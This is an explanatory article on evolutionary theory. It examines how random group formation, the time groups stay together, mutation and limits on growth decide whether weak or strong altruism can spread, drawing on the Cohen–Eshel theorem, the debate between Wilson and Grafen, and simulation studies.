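Because random groups at T = 1 favour only weak altruism, the importance of Wilson's result depends partly on what weak altruism is. Alan Grafen argued in 1984 that a weak altruist is merely refusing, out of self-interest, to be spiteful. Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself to harm another. In the pair with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator that switched to defecting would have 0.5 fewer offspring and leave its partner with 1.5 fewer. A cooperator that declines to do this is acting in its own interest, so there is no sacrifice to explain. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith list Grafen and W. D. Hamilton, the British biologist who founded the theory of kin selection, among those who reserve the word altruism for cases where the actor would do better by defecting.

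Wilson answers that natural selection acts on relative fitness, which is lower for a weak altruist than for the defectors in its group. His 1989 article distinguishes two versions of the claim that adaptations evolve by individual selection. In "valid individualism", "individual selection" means selection within groups. The claim is then informative, because it implies that traits such as weak altruism should not evolve. In "cheap individualism", the biologist averages each type's fitness over all groups and says that individual selection favours the type with the higher average. Wilson accepts the calculation but objects to the label, because any trait that spreads has the higher average and so the claim excludes nothing.

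Wilson's example is the myxoma virus, which people released in Australia to control rabbits. Fast-multiplying strains outcompete milder ones inside a rabbit, but they kill it sooner, and the mosquitoes that spread the virus bite only live rabbits. The virus became less deadly within a few years. In a 1979 textbook, the biologist Douglas Futuyma compared the strains across all rabbits and concluded that mildness had evolved because it benefited individual parasites. Wilson sees the same facts as selection between groups, with the viruses in each rabbit forming one group, and notes that Futuyma agreed in the textbook's second edition.

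Grafen's test separates two kinds of trait that can evolve, so the charge of cheap individualism does not quite fit it. He asks whether an individual would have more offspring by cooperating than by defecting among the same groupmates, and the answer can be no even when cooperation spreads. In the *Unto Others* example, every cooperator would have one more offspring if it stopped helping, yet the average cooperator has more offspring than the average defector. Grafen's test classes that behaviour as altruism and weak altruism as self-interest.

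Wilson's definition also has difficulties. Gildenhuys points out that if altruism is any behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness relative to others, an animal that bites off its own leg is an altruist. Sober and Wilson can exclude this case because they also require altruism to raise the group's fitness, and groups of self-mutilators produce fewer offspring. But this requirement makes their definition depend on a group's total output as well as on what one individual does for another.

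Neither definition changes the prediction that weak altruism spreads in random groups at T = 1. Wilson is right that group structure matters, since in one large mixed population b/n would be close to zero and the trait would vanish. Grafen is also right that the mechanism cannot explain a sacrifice such as the vervet's alarm call if callers gain nothing from it. Wilson conceded in his 1975 paper that alarm calls which lower the caller's fitness need more than random variation between groups.

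In the conclusion to his thesis, Wilson wrote that the dispute had concentrated too much on altruism. For him, the basic question was whether populations maximise their collective fitness, and whether they do so by selfish or altruistic means was secondary. Random groups that last one generation only partly maximise it. A group of ten gains from any act with b > c, but selection favours the act only if b > 10c. If c is zero, any benefit to the whole group is enough, because cooperators and defectors do equally well inside each group and selection within groups does not oppose selection between them.

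### Does selection between groups cause the change?

Sober and Wilson describe within-group and between-group selection as opposing forces. Gildenhuys rejects this description, pointing out that the calculation for the two groups uses the fitness of four sets of individuals, the cooperators and defectors in each group, and never needs the fitness of a group. In his account, helping lowers the helper's fitness and raises the fitness of nearby cooperators and defectors. Over the two groups, cooperators have 238 more offspring than they would have had if no one had helped, and defectors have 162 more. Cooperators gain more because most of the help reaches other cooperators.

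He also thinks Simpson's paradox is a poor comparison. In the admissions example, an applicant's sex has no effect on the decision and is only associated with applying to an easier department. Cooperation does affect reproduction: it reduces the helper's own and increases that of others of the same type. This is a fair objection to the analogy as an account of causes, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the reversal.

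The complaint about missing group fitness is weaker, because group output does appear in the table, as 1,080 and 1,320, and the between-group term of the Price equation uses it directly. A group can be described by the average number of offspring of each type (9.96 and 11.01 for the first group) or by its total output and the cooperators' share of it (1,080 and 18.4 per cent). Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show that the two descriptions contain the same information, so either can be calculated from the other. They recommend switching between them, since each makes some facts easier to see. Sober and Wilson accept the equivalence but hold that only the second, two-level description reflects the actual causes.

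Krupp raises a harder problem for that claim. Suppose that a trait gives its bearer one extra offspring and has no effect on anyone else. In the same two groups, with a baseline of 10 offspring, the trait's frequency would rise by 2.4 percentage points. The Price equation would assign 0.9 of those points to selection between groups, because the group with more bearers has more offspring. Yet the individuals would have reproduced just as much without the groups. The between-group term measures an association between a group's composition and its output, so it cannot show that living in a group caused anything.

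Some biologists prefer contextual analysis, which estimates separately how an individual's fitness depends on its own type and on its group's composition. For the trait that affects only its bearer, this method correctly gives a group effect of zero. In the public goods game, the individual effect is −c and the group effect is b. The change in p is proportional to bV − cp(1 − p), which gives the same condition for cooperation as before but divides the change differently between individual and group effects.

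Contextual analysis fails in a different case, when the members of each group compete for shares of a fixed supply. Every group then has the same output, but an individual's success still depends on its companions, so the method indicates selection between groups that do not differ in output. Krupp concludes that no statistical formula can identify the level of selection unless the researcher already knows how the trait affects fitness.

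The phrase "group fitness" is also ambiguous. Krupp distinguishes a group's success in producing individuals, which is the meaning haystack models use, from its success in producing new groups. Gildenhuys adds that a productive group in Sober and Wilson's model does not produce other productive groups, because its members scatter and join strangers. This weakens the analogy with individual organisms, whose offspring resemble them, but it does not change the calculation of how many cooperators reach the pool.

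The objections are stronger where groups have no clear boundaries. Wilson wanted his theory to cover plants and territorial animals, each of which affects only its nearest neighbours and so stands at the centre of its own trait group. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that altruism can evolve in such populations but that selection at several levels is the wrong description of how. In a haystack model the groups are distinct and everyone belongs to exactly one, so the description can at least be applied. Kin selection is an equivalent way to calculate the same results, and West and colleagues quote Grafen's view that the choice of approach is "purely didactic".

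### Strong altruism with two parents

The rule against benefits that go only to others assumes that each offspring copies a single parent. In 1975, Hamilton reached the same negative conclusion as Wilson with a slightly different model. In Hamilton's model, members of a random group compete with each other to become parents, and the group's total fitness determines how many offspring it produces. When cooperators are rare, their numbers are multiplied by 1 − c each cycle, with c measured as a fraction of baseline fitness, so they disappear.

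Strong altruism can spread in Fontanari and Santos's version of Hamilton's model, described earlier, where every offspring has two different parents. It can no longer spread if individuals can mate with themselves, so sexual reproduction alone is not enough. The requirement for two different parents makes the difference by limiting how far the fittest members of a group can monopolise reproduction.

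In the Price equation, the between-group part stays the same because a group's output still depends on its members' total fitness. The loss of cooperators within mixed groups becomes smaller, and in a mixed pair it is zero.

In a larger group, having two parents per offspring only reduces the cooperators' loss. With four founders, c = 0.1 and a benefit of 2.94, rare cooperators are just at the threshold for invasion. A lone cooperator raises its group's expected output from 4 offspring to 6.84. If each offspring had one parent, 13.2 per cent of them would be cooperators, an average of 0.9 cooperators per group, and cooperation would decline. With two parents, 14.6 per cent would be cooperators, an average of one per group, so the cooperator would just replace itself.

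The required benefit grows quickly with group size. When the cost is close to zero, the benefit must be more than (n − 1)(2n − 3) times the cost, which is 15 times for groups of four and 91 times for groups of eight. Rare cooperators cannot invade at all if c is greater than 1/(2n − 3).

Cooperation can survive higher costs if it is already common. Even when c = 1, so that a cooperator without help has no offspring, the population is bistable if the benefit is large enough, meaning that either type can take over depending on how common cooperators are at the start. For very large benefits, the threshold starting frequency of cooperators is near p = (4n − 6)c/b, where n is the group size. In groups of four with a benefit of 100 times the cost, cooperators take over if they start above roughly 10 per cent. Simulations with 400 to 3,200 groups gave similar results, although chance sometimes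 decided which type won near the threshold. Cooperation needed a smaller benefit when the sexes were separate, because males then compete only with males and females only with females.

Fontanari and Santos suggest that viruses infecting the same cell might meet these conditions, since some viruses combine genetic material from two parents as they replicate. They also look for very large benefits among early self-copying molecules, where an enzyme encoded by one molecule could have sped up reactions by many orders of magnitude. But the models they cite for those molecules use a whole-group benefit. With b so much larger than c, b/n could exceed c, and cooperation could spread in random groups even if every molecule had only one parent.

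## Why does cooperation collapse when groups stay together too long, and does it always?

In random groups that last one generation, cooperation spreads only if it is weak altruism. Keeping groups together longer helps both the more cooperative groups and the defectors inside mixed ones. The usual view is that the defectors eventually win, so cooperation depends on frequent dispersal. Powers and colleagues explain the reasoning in their study of punishment and credit it to Wilson's 1987 simulations and *Unto Others*.

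### The all-defect argument

A mixed group can settle only in a state with no cooperators, and a longer T brings it closer to that state. If T is long enough, every group founded with even one defector is almost all defectors by dispersal, so it sends hardly any cooperators to the pool, however many of its founders cooperated.

Frequent dispersal interrupts this process by breaking up groups while they still contain cooperators. Powers and colleagues conclude that a large T eliminates cooperation in classic haystack models, where mixed groups have no equilibrium that includes cooperators, but that frequent dispersal can keep cooperation stable in the population as a whole.

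Simulations often show the rise and fall that this argument predicts. *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012) describes a computer model of bacteria that cannot move and so grow into clusters of relatives. In one version, the cooperators' share of the whole population peaks after 14 generations and then starts to fall. Mixing the cells and spreading them out again from time to time could prevent this fall.

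But the argument applies only to groups with a defector among their founders. A group founded entirely by cooperators has nobody to exploit it, so it stays cooperative and keeps growing at the highest rate. In Powers and colleagues' model, groups grow without limit and mutation happens only at dispersal. With their values of b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and without punishment, a purely cooperative group multiplies by 2.8 each generation and an all-defect group by 2. After 20 generations the cooperative group is more than 800 times as large. Whether a long T destroys cooperation therefore depends on how many purely cooperative groups form and how much they can grow.

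### How large groups become

Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel worked out mathematically how the time T that groups stay together affects cooperation in *On the founder effect and the evolution of altruistic traits* (1976). In Bergstrom's version of their model, groups have randomly chosen founders, and their members play the linear public goods game continuously. Defectors reproduce at the rate a + bx and cooperators at the rate a + bx − c, where a is the baseline rate, x is the current fraction of cooperators in the group, bx is the benefit they provide to each member, and c is the cost of cooperating. (Bergstrom's article mistakenly prints the cost on the defectors' rate.)

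The two rates always differ by c, so the fraction of cooperators in a group follows the earlier equation, dx/dt = −c x(1 − x). If the group starts with a fraction x₀, the solution is

x(T) = x₀e^(−cT) / Q, where Q = 1 − x₀ + x₀e^(−cT).

The group as a whole grows at the average of its members' rates, a + (b − c)x. Since the integral of x from founding to dispersal is −(ln Q)/c, the number of dispersers per founder is

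G = e^(aT) · Q^(−(b − c)/c).

An all-defect group has G = e^(aT), so the other factor, Q^(−(b − c)/c), is how many times larger a group becomes because some of its founders cooperated. In a mixed group, Q falls towards 1 − x₀ but never below it, so this factor cannot exceed (1 − x₀)^(−(b − c)/c), however long the group lasts. In a purely cooperative group, Q equals e^(−cT), so the factor is e^((b − c)T), which grows without limit as T increases.

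The table shows the size of groups with four founders, relative to an all-defect group of the same age, when b = 0.3 and c = 0.1.

| Cooperators among the four founders | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 55 | 22,000 | none |

At T = 50, a group founded by three cooperators and one defector is still more than 15 times as large as an all-defect group, but 98 per cent of its members are defectors. The help its founders gave has therefore mostly produced defectors. Almost all the cooperators in the pool come from the purely cooperative groups.

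### The Cohen–Eshel theorem

Cohen and Eshel proved that the outcome depends on T in the following way, provided that b > c > 0:

- If T is small, the population has one stable outcome. Everyone cooperates if b/n > c, and everyone defects if b/n < c.
- If T is large enough, the population is bistable. All-cooperate and all-defect are both stable, whether b/n is above or below c.

Bergstrom explains the result for small T by noting that a group's composition hardly changes before dispersal. The founders' payoffs are close to those of a single round of the public goods game, so the rule is the same as for T = 1. To explain the result for large T, he considers a defector that founds a group with n − 1 cooperators. The defector's descendants soon fill the group and have nobody left to exploit, while purely cooperative groups keep growing quickly. In the end the defector has fewer descendants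 than an ordinary cooperator.

The growth rates also show how large T has to be. When cooperators are rare, nearly all of them found groups with n − 1 defectors, where they reproduce at the rate a + bx − c. Nearly all defectors live in groups without cooperators and reproduce at the rate a. Cooperators therefore gain on the rest of the population only while bx is greater than c. Since x starts at 1/n and falls from there, rare cooperators don't gain at any T if b/n is less than c. If b/n is greater than c, they build up a lead until x drops to c/b, and then lose it.

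With n = 4, c = 0.1 and b = 0.6, cooperation is weak altruism, because b/n (0.15) is greater than c. A rare cooperator does best relative to a typical defector at T ≈ 5.1, when it has 13 per cent more descendants. This advantage is gone by T ≈ 10.9, so rare cooperators spread only if the groups disperse before then. At T = 20, a rare cooperator has 42 per cent fewer descendants than a typical defector.

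In the opposite situation, a rare defector in a cooperative population reproduces at the rate a + bx in a group that started with n − 1 cooperators, while ordinary cooperators reproduce at a + b − c. The defector's advantage in growth rate is therefore c − b(1 − x). As its descendants fill the group, this advantage falls from c − b/n towards c − b, which is negative. The defector is at a disadvantage from the start if b/n is greater than c, but gains for a while before falling behind if b/n is less than c.

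With b = 0.3 and the same n and c, cooperation is strong altruism, because b/n is only 0.075. The defector's lead reaches about 5 per cent at T ≈ 4.1 and disappears by T ≈ 7.9, so a fully cooperative population can resist rare defectors only if its groups stay together longer than that. With a smaller benefit the groups must last longer, about 22 units at b = 0.2.

A long T thus has opposite effects on the two kinds of altruism. It prevents weak altruism from spreading when rare, although an established cooperative population remains stable. For strong altruism in random groups, frequent dispersal leads to the all-defect equilibrium from any starting point, and cooperation can survive only if T is long. This is consistent with Bergstrom's iron rule because, in the example with b = 0.3, the game between founders stops being a prisoner's dilemma once T passes 7.9. A founder with three cooperative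 companions then has more descendants if it cooperates.

The starting frequency that cooperators need to take over also falls as T grows, because purely cooperative groups become so large that a few of them are enough. In the same example, cooperators must start above about 81 per cent of the population at T = 10, 35 per cent at T = 20 and 3.7 per cent at T = 50. In the example with b = 0.6, the threshold at T = 20 is 2.5 per cent.

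So the all-defect argument does not by itself show that cooperation always collapses when T is large. Cooperation collapses only if purely cooperative groups are too rare, if defectors get into them before dispersal, or if something limits their growth.

### When cooperators are rare

The thresholds above assume an infinite population, which always contains some purely cooperative groups. If 3.7 per cent of the population cooperates and groups form at random, only about one group in 500,000 is founded by four cooperators. A population of a few thousand groups would usually have none, so all its cooperators would live in mixed groups. At T = 50, their share would then fall from 3.7 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent in a single cycle. The all-defect argument therefore correctly predicts the outcome at large T for a real population that starts with few cooperators, even though the population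 is close to the threshold in the equations.

Cooper and Wallace simulated groups with an others-only benefit, founding them at random from a population that was half altruists and never dispersing them. Without mutation, altruists eventually took over the whole population in every run where at least one group started with only altruists, and died out in every other run. The ratio of benefit to cost didn't change how often they took over, because it doesn't affect who founds a group.

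The probability that at least one of M groups starts with altruists only is close to

1 − [1 − (1/2)ⁿ]^M.

With 20 groups, the chance that at least one is founded entirely by cooperators falls from over 99 per cent with two founders per group to 2 per cent with ten. With 100 groups of eight, Cooper and Wallace observed cooperators taking over in 31 per cent of runs. These groups stay together indefinitely, so cooperation can survive even at the largest possible T, but only if the single round of founding happens to produce an all-cooperator group.

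### Mutants and incomers

Cooper and Wallace, like Pollock, thought it unrealistic to assume that such groups stay free of mutants. When they let 1 per cent of individuals change type in each generation, the takeovers stopped. Altruism could still rise for a time, but it always declined eventually if the groups never dispersed.

Adding mutation to Cohen and Eshel's equations shows why it makes such a difference. Suppose that cooperators turn into defectors at a small rate μ and that no defectors turn back. In a group founded only by cooperators, the ratio of defectors to cooperators after a time t is

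[μ/(c + μ)] · (e^((c + μ)t) − 1).

With c = 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, defectors make up half of the group after 69 units of time. If mutation is a hundred times rarer, this takes 115 units. The added delay is short because new defectors multiply exponentially, and rarer mutation only lowers the number they start from.

Mutation also limits how far these groups can get ahead of an all-defect group. Their lead eventually approaches ((c + μ)/μ)^((b − c)/c), the same limit as for a group that starts with a fraction μ/(c + μ) of defectors and has no mutation. With c = 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, that fraction is about one in a thousand. Over a long enough time, every group therefore behaves like a mixed group, and the all-defect argument applies to all of them.

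The equations give a value of T beyond which cooperation cannot last:

T = (b/c) · ln((c + μ)/μ) / (c + μ).

Past this point, even a cooperator in an all-cooperator group leaves fewer cooperating descendants than a defector in an all-defector group leaves defecting ones. Cooperation then declines from any starting frequency. For b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the limit is about 207 when μ is 0.0001 and about 65 when μ is 0.01. Cooperation may collapse well before that, since the formula compares a cooperator in the best possible group with a defector in the worst.

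This calculation treats mutation as a steady trickle. In a real group, the first mutant appears at a random moment, so some groups stay purely cooperative for longer than the formula implies. The difference may not matter much for the overall outcome. Cooper and Wallace simulated both a steady trickle and random individual mutations and got nearly the same results.

Defectors arriving from other groups have a similar effect. If their numbers rise in proportion to the size of the group they enter, they act like a higher mutation rate. Even a single arriving defector turns a purely cooperative group into a mixed one.

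### Limits on growth

Cohen and Eshel's equations also let groups grow without limit. In the table above, a purely cooperative group at T = 50 is 22,000 times as large as an all-defect group, but no patch of food could support a group that large for long.

Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, studied the effect of a limit on growth in a model of bacterial colonies. Colonies with more cooperators grow faster and can become larger, but death rates rise as a colony fills up, so each one approaches a maximum size. By the time T is very long, every colony contains a single type. Let R be the size of a purely cooperative colony at that point, divided by the size of an all-defect one, and let P be the fraction of colonies that are purely cooperative. After dispersal, the new fraction of cooperators in the population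 is

p′ = R P / (R P + 1 − P).

If every colony has exactly n founders and selection eliminates cooperators from every mixed colony, P is pⁿ. Cooperators then increase under the same condition as in Maynard Smith's model with n founders, with R in place of 1 + K. His model is therefore the long-T limit of a haystack model with limited growth. As before, full cooperation can resist rare defectors only if R > n. In Cohen and Eshel's model, R exceeds n once T is long enough, provided b > c, but with limited growth a longer T cannot make up for an R that is too low.

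*The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* includes simulations in which selfish individuals slowly displace cooperators. A purely cooperative group can reach a size of 100 and a purely selfish one about 53, so R is 1.9. That is too low to sustain cooperation, even with two founders per group, if groups last until the cooperators in mixed groups have gone. But the simulated groups dispersed after 30 time steps, long before that happened. Cooperators started as half the population, took over completely when groups were small, and died out only when groups had more than ten founders. In this case, frequent dispersal does sustain cooperation, as Powers and colleagues claim.

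Melbinger and colleagues used a larger advantage, R = 9.9, and let the number of founders vary at random around an average. With an average of five founders, the outcome depends on T, the time groups stay together. One unit of T is the time a small all-defect colony takes to grow about 2.7-fold. At T = 4, the population tends towards a stable mixture of both types, and even a single cooperative mutant has a chance of spreading. At T = 20, the population is bistable, and by the formula above, cooperators need to start at more than about 61 per cent of the population to increase.

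The mixture at T = 4 arises because the colonies disperse soon after their period of fastest growth. In each cycle, the cooperators' share of the population first rises because the more cooperative colonies grow faster. It then falls as these colonies approach their maximum size while selection within colonies continues. A longer T prolongs this decline.

A single mutant can still die out where the equations give it an advantage. In simulations with T = 4 and 200 colonies, the mutant's descendants persisted in one run but had disappeared by the fifth dispersal in another. Melbinger and colleagues found that a mutant's chances fall as the founding size increases, and fall faster when T is longer.

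Variation in the number of founders helps cooperators because some colonies then have only one founder, and a lone cooperator starts a purely cooperative colony however rare cooperators are in the population. If every colony had exactly five founders, the threshold at very long T would be about 74 per cent instead of 61. With an average below about 3.6 founders, the same formula implies that rare cooperators spread even when T is so long that every mixed colony loses its cooperators. This is because more than a tenth of the colonies have a single founder, and a cooperative colony grows almost ten times as large as an all-defect one. Melbinger and colleagues' model leaves out mutation, which would eventually undo this result too by producing defectors that invade cooperative colonies.

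### When all groups reach the same size

Growth limits harm cooperation most when every group has the same maximum size. Taylor and Wilson point out that helping then affects only which types of dispersers a group sends out, not how many. Any extra descendants that a cooperator gives its group mates must replace other members' descendants. They concluded that altruism could apparently never spread under these conditions unless the members of each group were genetically identical.

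The between-group term in the Price equation is then zero, leaving only the cooperators' losses within groups. R is also 1 in this case, so even a population of only cooperators cannot resist rare defectors.

*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), a review of theory and experiments, describes a bacterial model in which groups differ in size at first but end up equal. Some bacteria produce pyoverdine, a siderophore (a molecule that collects iron). Groups with more producers have more iron and grow faster, so the producers' share of the whole population rises. But pyoverdine accumulates in every group that has any producers, and above a certain concentration, adding more doesn't speed up growth. The groups with more producers use up their food first and stop growing, and the others catch up. The producers' overall share then falls, typically below its starting value.

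The rise is larger and lasts longer if pyoverdine accumulates slowly compared with cell division, because groups with few producers then stay short of iron for many generations. If it accumulates quickly, a few producers soon supply a whole group, and producer-rich groups have only a brief advantage. The rise is also smaller if making pyoverdine greatly slows a producer's growth. So how soon groups must disperse depends partly on how quickly the benefit of cooperation builds up and levels off.

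In this model, mixed groups keep some producers however long T is, because the cells become dormant when the food runs out. Dormancy stops both growth and selection within groups, so the producers' share stays constant until dispersal. If producers grow 5 per cent more slowly than non-producers and each group grows a thousandfold before its food runs out, a group that starts with half producers ends with about 41 per cent. If all groups have nearly the same composition and this happens in every cycle, producers make up only about 3 per cent of the population after ten cycles. Dispersing before the producer-poor groups have caught up with the producer-rich ones can make the producers' share rise in each cycle instead of falling.

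## How long should groups stay together?

Mixed groups that stay together too long lose their cooperators. For strong altruism, groups can also break up too soon. If they form at random and disperse after every generation, strong altruism declines from any starting frequency, apart from special cases such as Fontanari and Santos's model with two parents per offspring. Cooper and Wallace prove this for an others-only benefit in a finite population of N individuals, where cooperators increase only if

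−1/(N − 1) > c/b.

This cannot happen, because the left-hand side is negative and the right-hand side is positive. The minus sign appears because a cooperator cannot be its own companion, so it meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does.

Fletcher and Zwick (2004) argue in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups* that results like this rule out strong altruism only when groups last one generation. They found that it can evolve if groups stay together for a second generation. Many theorists had concluded from such results that strong altruism cannot evolve in random groups at all.

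### What a second generation changes

Groups of two are enough to show how this works. Suppose that half of all individuals cooperate and that pairs form at random. Each individual has two offspring by default, but a cooperator has one fewer (c = 1) and its partner has four more (b = 4). Out of every four pairs, on average, one contains two cooperators, one contains two defectors and two are mixed.

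There is no assortment among the founding pairs, since half of the cooperators and half of the defectors are paired with a cooperator. In the all-cooperator pair, each member has five offspring. In each of the two mixed pairs, the cooperator has one and the defector six. In the all-defector pair, each member has two. The four groups now hold 12 cooperators and 16 defectors, so dispersing now would leave cooperators at 43 per cent of the population, down from 50.

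But after the first generation, most cooperators now live together. Ten of the 12 are in a group without defectors, which is now the largest group. On average, 83 per cent of a cooperator's companions cooperate, compared with 12.5 per cent of a defector's. Multiplied by b, this difference means that a cooperator receives help worth 2.8 more offspring than a defector does, and gives up only 1 by cooperating. After the second generation there are 52 cooperators and 40 defectors, so the cooperators' share has risen to 57 per cent.

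The table shows how many descendants each founder has if the groups disperse after one generation or after two.

| Founder | Companion | Descendants at T = 1 | Descendants at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 5 | 25 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 6 | 16 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 1 | 1 |
| Defector | Defector | 2 | 4 |

The founders are in a prisoner's dilemma at T = 1 but a stag hunt at T = 2, because a founder with a cooperative companion then has more descendants if it cooperates too. Bergstrom's iron rule no longer applies at T = 2. The population is bistable, and cooperators increase if they start as more than a quarter of it. If they start as half, they reach about 95 per cent after eight cycles, even though their share falls in the first generation of every cycle. Fletcher and Zwick call this kind of repeated gain a ratchet.

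Fletcher, in *Theories and Models of the Evolution of Altruism*, gives a general form of the requirement for groups of n with a whole-group benefit. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's companions, and e_D the average number among a defector's. Cooperators increase when

e_C − e_D > cn/b − 1.

In newly founded random groups, the left-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to b/n > c, the definition of weak altruism. If every group contained exactly one cooperator, the left-hand side would be −1 and even weak altruism would decline. Strong altruism needs the left-hand side to be positive, which unequal growth can achieve without cooperators seeking each other out.

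Using mathematics and simulations, Fletcher and Zwick report that strong altruism can increase even if it starts rare, if some individuals migrate between groups, if no group consists entirely of cooperators, if population growth is limited, or if the model excludes kin selection. The example of pairs above does not show all of this. There, a rare cooperator would nearly always be paired with a defector and leave one grandchild, while a typical defector would leave four. The gain in the second generation also comes entirely from the purely cooperative pair.

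### Groups that begin as siblings

The initial loss occurs because the founders are strangers who help one another. In D. S. Wilson's 1987 simulations of the haystack model, a single mated female founds each group, and the altruism is among her descendants. As Taylor and Wilson describe the design, one gene controls the behaviour, and a single copy of the altruistic version makes its carrier an altruist. Each female has a clutch of five, and her descendants mate at random within the group for many generations before dispersal. As in Maynard Smith's model, some females then mate at home. All the mated females compete to found the next groups.

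The threshold for altruism fell from a b/c of about 1.8 when no females mated at home to about 1.4 when half of them did. The altruistic and selfish versions of the gene coexisted over narrow ranges of b/c.

These results differ from Maynard Smith's mainly in how much the starting frequency matters. Wilson's mixed groups lose their altruists gradually, so unlike Maynard Smith's, they still send some to the pool. Taylor and Wilson found that the altruism gene's success in Wilson's simulations depended only slightly on its frequency.

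Rarity is less of an obstacle here because, if one parent carries a single copy of the altruistic gene, half of the brood will inherit it on average. An altruist can therefore expect half of its siblings to be altruists, however rare the gene is elsewhere. Taylor and Wilson calculate that, with weak selection and no mating at home, altruism among siblings spreads if b is more than twice c. For altruism one generation later, in groups descended from five siblings, the threshold falls to 1.8, close to the value in Wilson's simulations. Taylor and Wilson explain both thresholds by relatedness.

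So for sibling groups, dispersal after one generation isn't necessarily too soon. The comparison is limited because Wilson's simulations left out random changes in gene frequency after the second generation. Taylor and Wilson call this omission "somewhat artificial", since such changes would continue in any small group.

### The favourable range of T

Cooper and Wallace investigated how long groups should last when the founders are random individuals who help one another from the start. In their model, the benefit of helping goes only to others. They gave everyone a baseline of one offspring, set c at 1, and varied b and the founding size from 2 to 10. In one version of the simulation, individuals met in random pairs within their groups. A faster version applied the average payoffs to each group, and the two gave much the same results. They ran the faster version 1,000 times for each combination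 of values, always starting with cooperators as half the population.

When the groups formed once and never dispersed, the cooperators' share of the population followed one of four courses:

- It fell, recovered and rose to 100 per cent, which happened only without mutation.
- It fell, recovered to more than 50 per cent and then declined towards zero.
- It fell and partly recovered, but began to decline again before reaching 50 per cent.
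- It fell continuously.

With 1 per cent mutation, the cooperators' share still rose above 50 per cent in some cases, for a limited number of generations. If the groups disperse during that period, cooperators start the next cycle with a larger share than before. Cooper and Wallace call this period the critical range of T.

A higher b/c widens this range at both ends, because cooperative groups outgrow the others sooner and defectors need longer to cancel their lead. A larger founding size narrows it, because larger random groups differ less from one another. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, for example, groups of four must last between 5 and 10 generations for cooperation to recover. As T increases, the largest founding size at which cooperation can recover rises, peaks at around eight generations, and then falls.

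Cooper and Wallace then let groups disperse and reform repeatedly, using three combinations of values.

| b/c | Founding size | Number of groups | Mutation | Critical range of T | T used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 | None | 2–15 | 8 | Cooperators took over in nearly all runs |
| 6 | 8 | 100 | None | 7–10 | 9 | Cooperators took over in some runs and died out in the rest |
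| 3 | 4 | 100 | 1% | 5–10 | 8 | Cooperators varied between about 65% and 81% |

With mutation, the population settles into a regular cycle. According to Cooper and Wallace's equations, cooperators make up about 75 per cent of the pool at dispersal. Their share drops to 66 per cent within two generations, as defectors exploit the cooperators in their new groups. It peaks in the sixth generation, when the most cooperative groups have outgrown the rest, and returns to 75 per cent by the eighth. Neither type disappears, although selection favours defectors in every mixed group.

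Cooperation can survive when T is somewhat above the critical range, although Cooper and Wallace say it cannot survive outside that range. The range shows only whether cooperators become more common when they start at 50 per cent. If their equations for the last case are applied to an unlimited number of groups with T = 11, cooperators fall from 50 to about 47 per cent in the first cycle and then stay there. At T = 12 they settle near 35 per cent. Cooperation might not last long at these levels in a small population, because chance could leave it without any highly cooperative groups.

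The upper limit also depends on mutation, which the Cohen–Eshel theorem leaves out.

### Which groups supply the cooperators?

Mutants soon appear in every group, but a group that starts without defectors still has a large advantage. The next table applies Cooper and Wallace's equations to groups of four with b = 3, c = 1 and 1 per cent mutation. Each entry shows the number of cooperators and the total size of the group.

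| Cooperators among the founders | After 2 generations | After 5 generations | After 8 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 of 36 | 800 of 884 | 13,600 of 17,900 |
| 3 | 10 of 22 | 6 of 91 | 1 of 111 |
| 2 | 1 of 12 | Fewer than 1 of 15 | Fewer than 1 of 16 |

By the eighth generation, a group with a single defector among its founders has almost no cooperators left. When the population is in its regular cycle, more than 99.9 per cent of the cooperators that disperse come from groups whose founders all cooperated. Cooperation therefore depends on these groups, even though mutation has introduced some defectors into them by the time they disperse.

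The result also depends on cooperative groups growing more than four thousandfold in eight generations, while groups founded by defectors hardly grow at all because the baseline of one offspring only replaces the parent. Cooper and Wallace put no limit on group size, and a limit would reduce the cooperative groups' advantage.

With eight founders, the outcome again depended on the first founding. Of the runs with a single founding, 31 per cent had a purely cooperative group, and cooperators took over in all of these. In 61 per cent of the single-founding runs, cooperators never got back to half the population. When the groups dispersed repeatedly, a purely cooperative group in the first cycle made another much more likely in the next, and so on until cooperators took over.

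In the remaining 8 per cent of those runs, cooperators recovered to more than half the population for a time even though every group had a defector among its founders, so purely cooperative groups are not always necessary. The evidence is clearer when b/c = 10, where cooperators eventually took over in nearly all runs, although with 20 groups of five the chance that at least one starts with five cooperators is only about 47 per cent.

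Mixed groups can achieve this, for example, when random groups of five are drawn from a population that is half cooperators and every group with five cooperators is discarded. The cooperators' share starts at 48.4 per cent. With b = 10 and c = 1, it falls to 42.2 per cent after one generation, then rises to 46.6 per cent after two and 50.4 per cent after three. Most of the recovery comes from the groups that started with four cooperators. After three generations they are still two-thirds cooperators, and each is about 450 times its original size. This agrees with Fletcher and Zwick's claim about populations without purely cooperative groups, though the benefit here is large. With b = 3 and groups of four, cooperators decline continuously if the purely cooperative groups are removed.

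### Can rare cooperators spread?

None of Cooper and Wallace's results show that cooperation can spread from a few individuals, because all of them start with cooperators at 50 per cent. Their payoffs make such a spread impossible. The baseline is one offspring and cooperating reduces this by one, so a cooperator whose group mates all defect has none. When cooperators are very rare, almost all of them are in groups like this. Their group mates benefit from their help, but they leave no descendants to benefit from later growth, and neither a larger b nor a different T can change this.

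In the case that produced the regular cycle, cooperators that start below roughly 7.5 per cent of the population decline until only new mutants maintain them, at about 1 per cent. This happens even if the number of groups is unlimited. Cooperators face a greater obstacle in a real population, where purely cooperative groups may fail to form. With 100 random groups of four, cooperators must make up about 29 per cent of the population for there to be an even chance that at least one group is purely cooperative.

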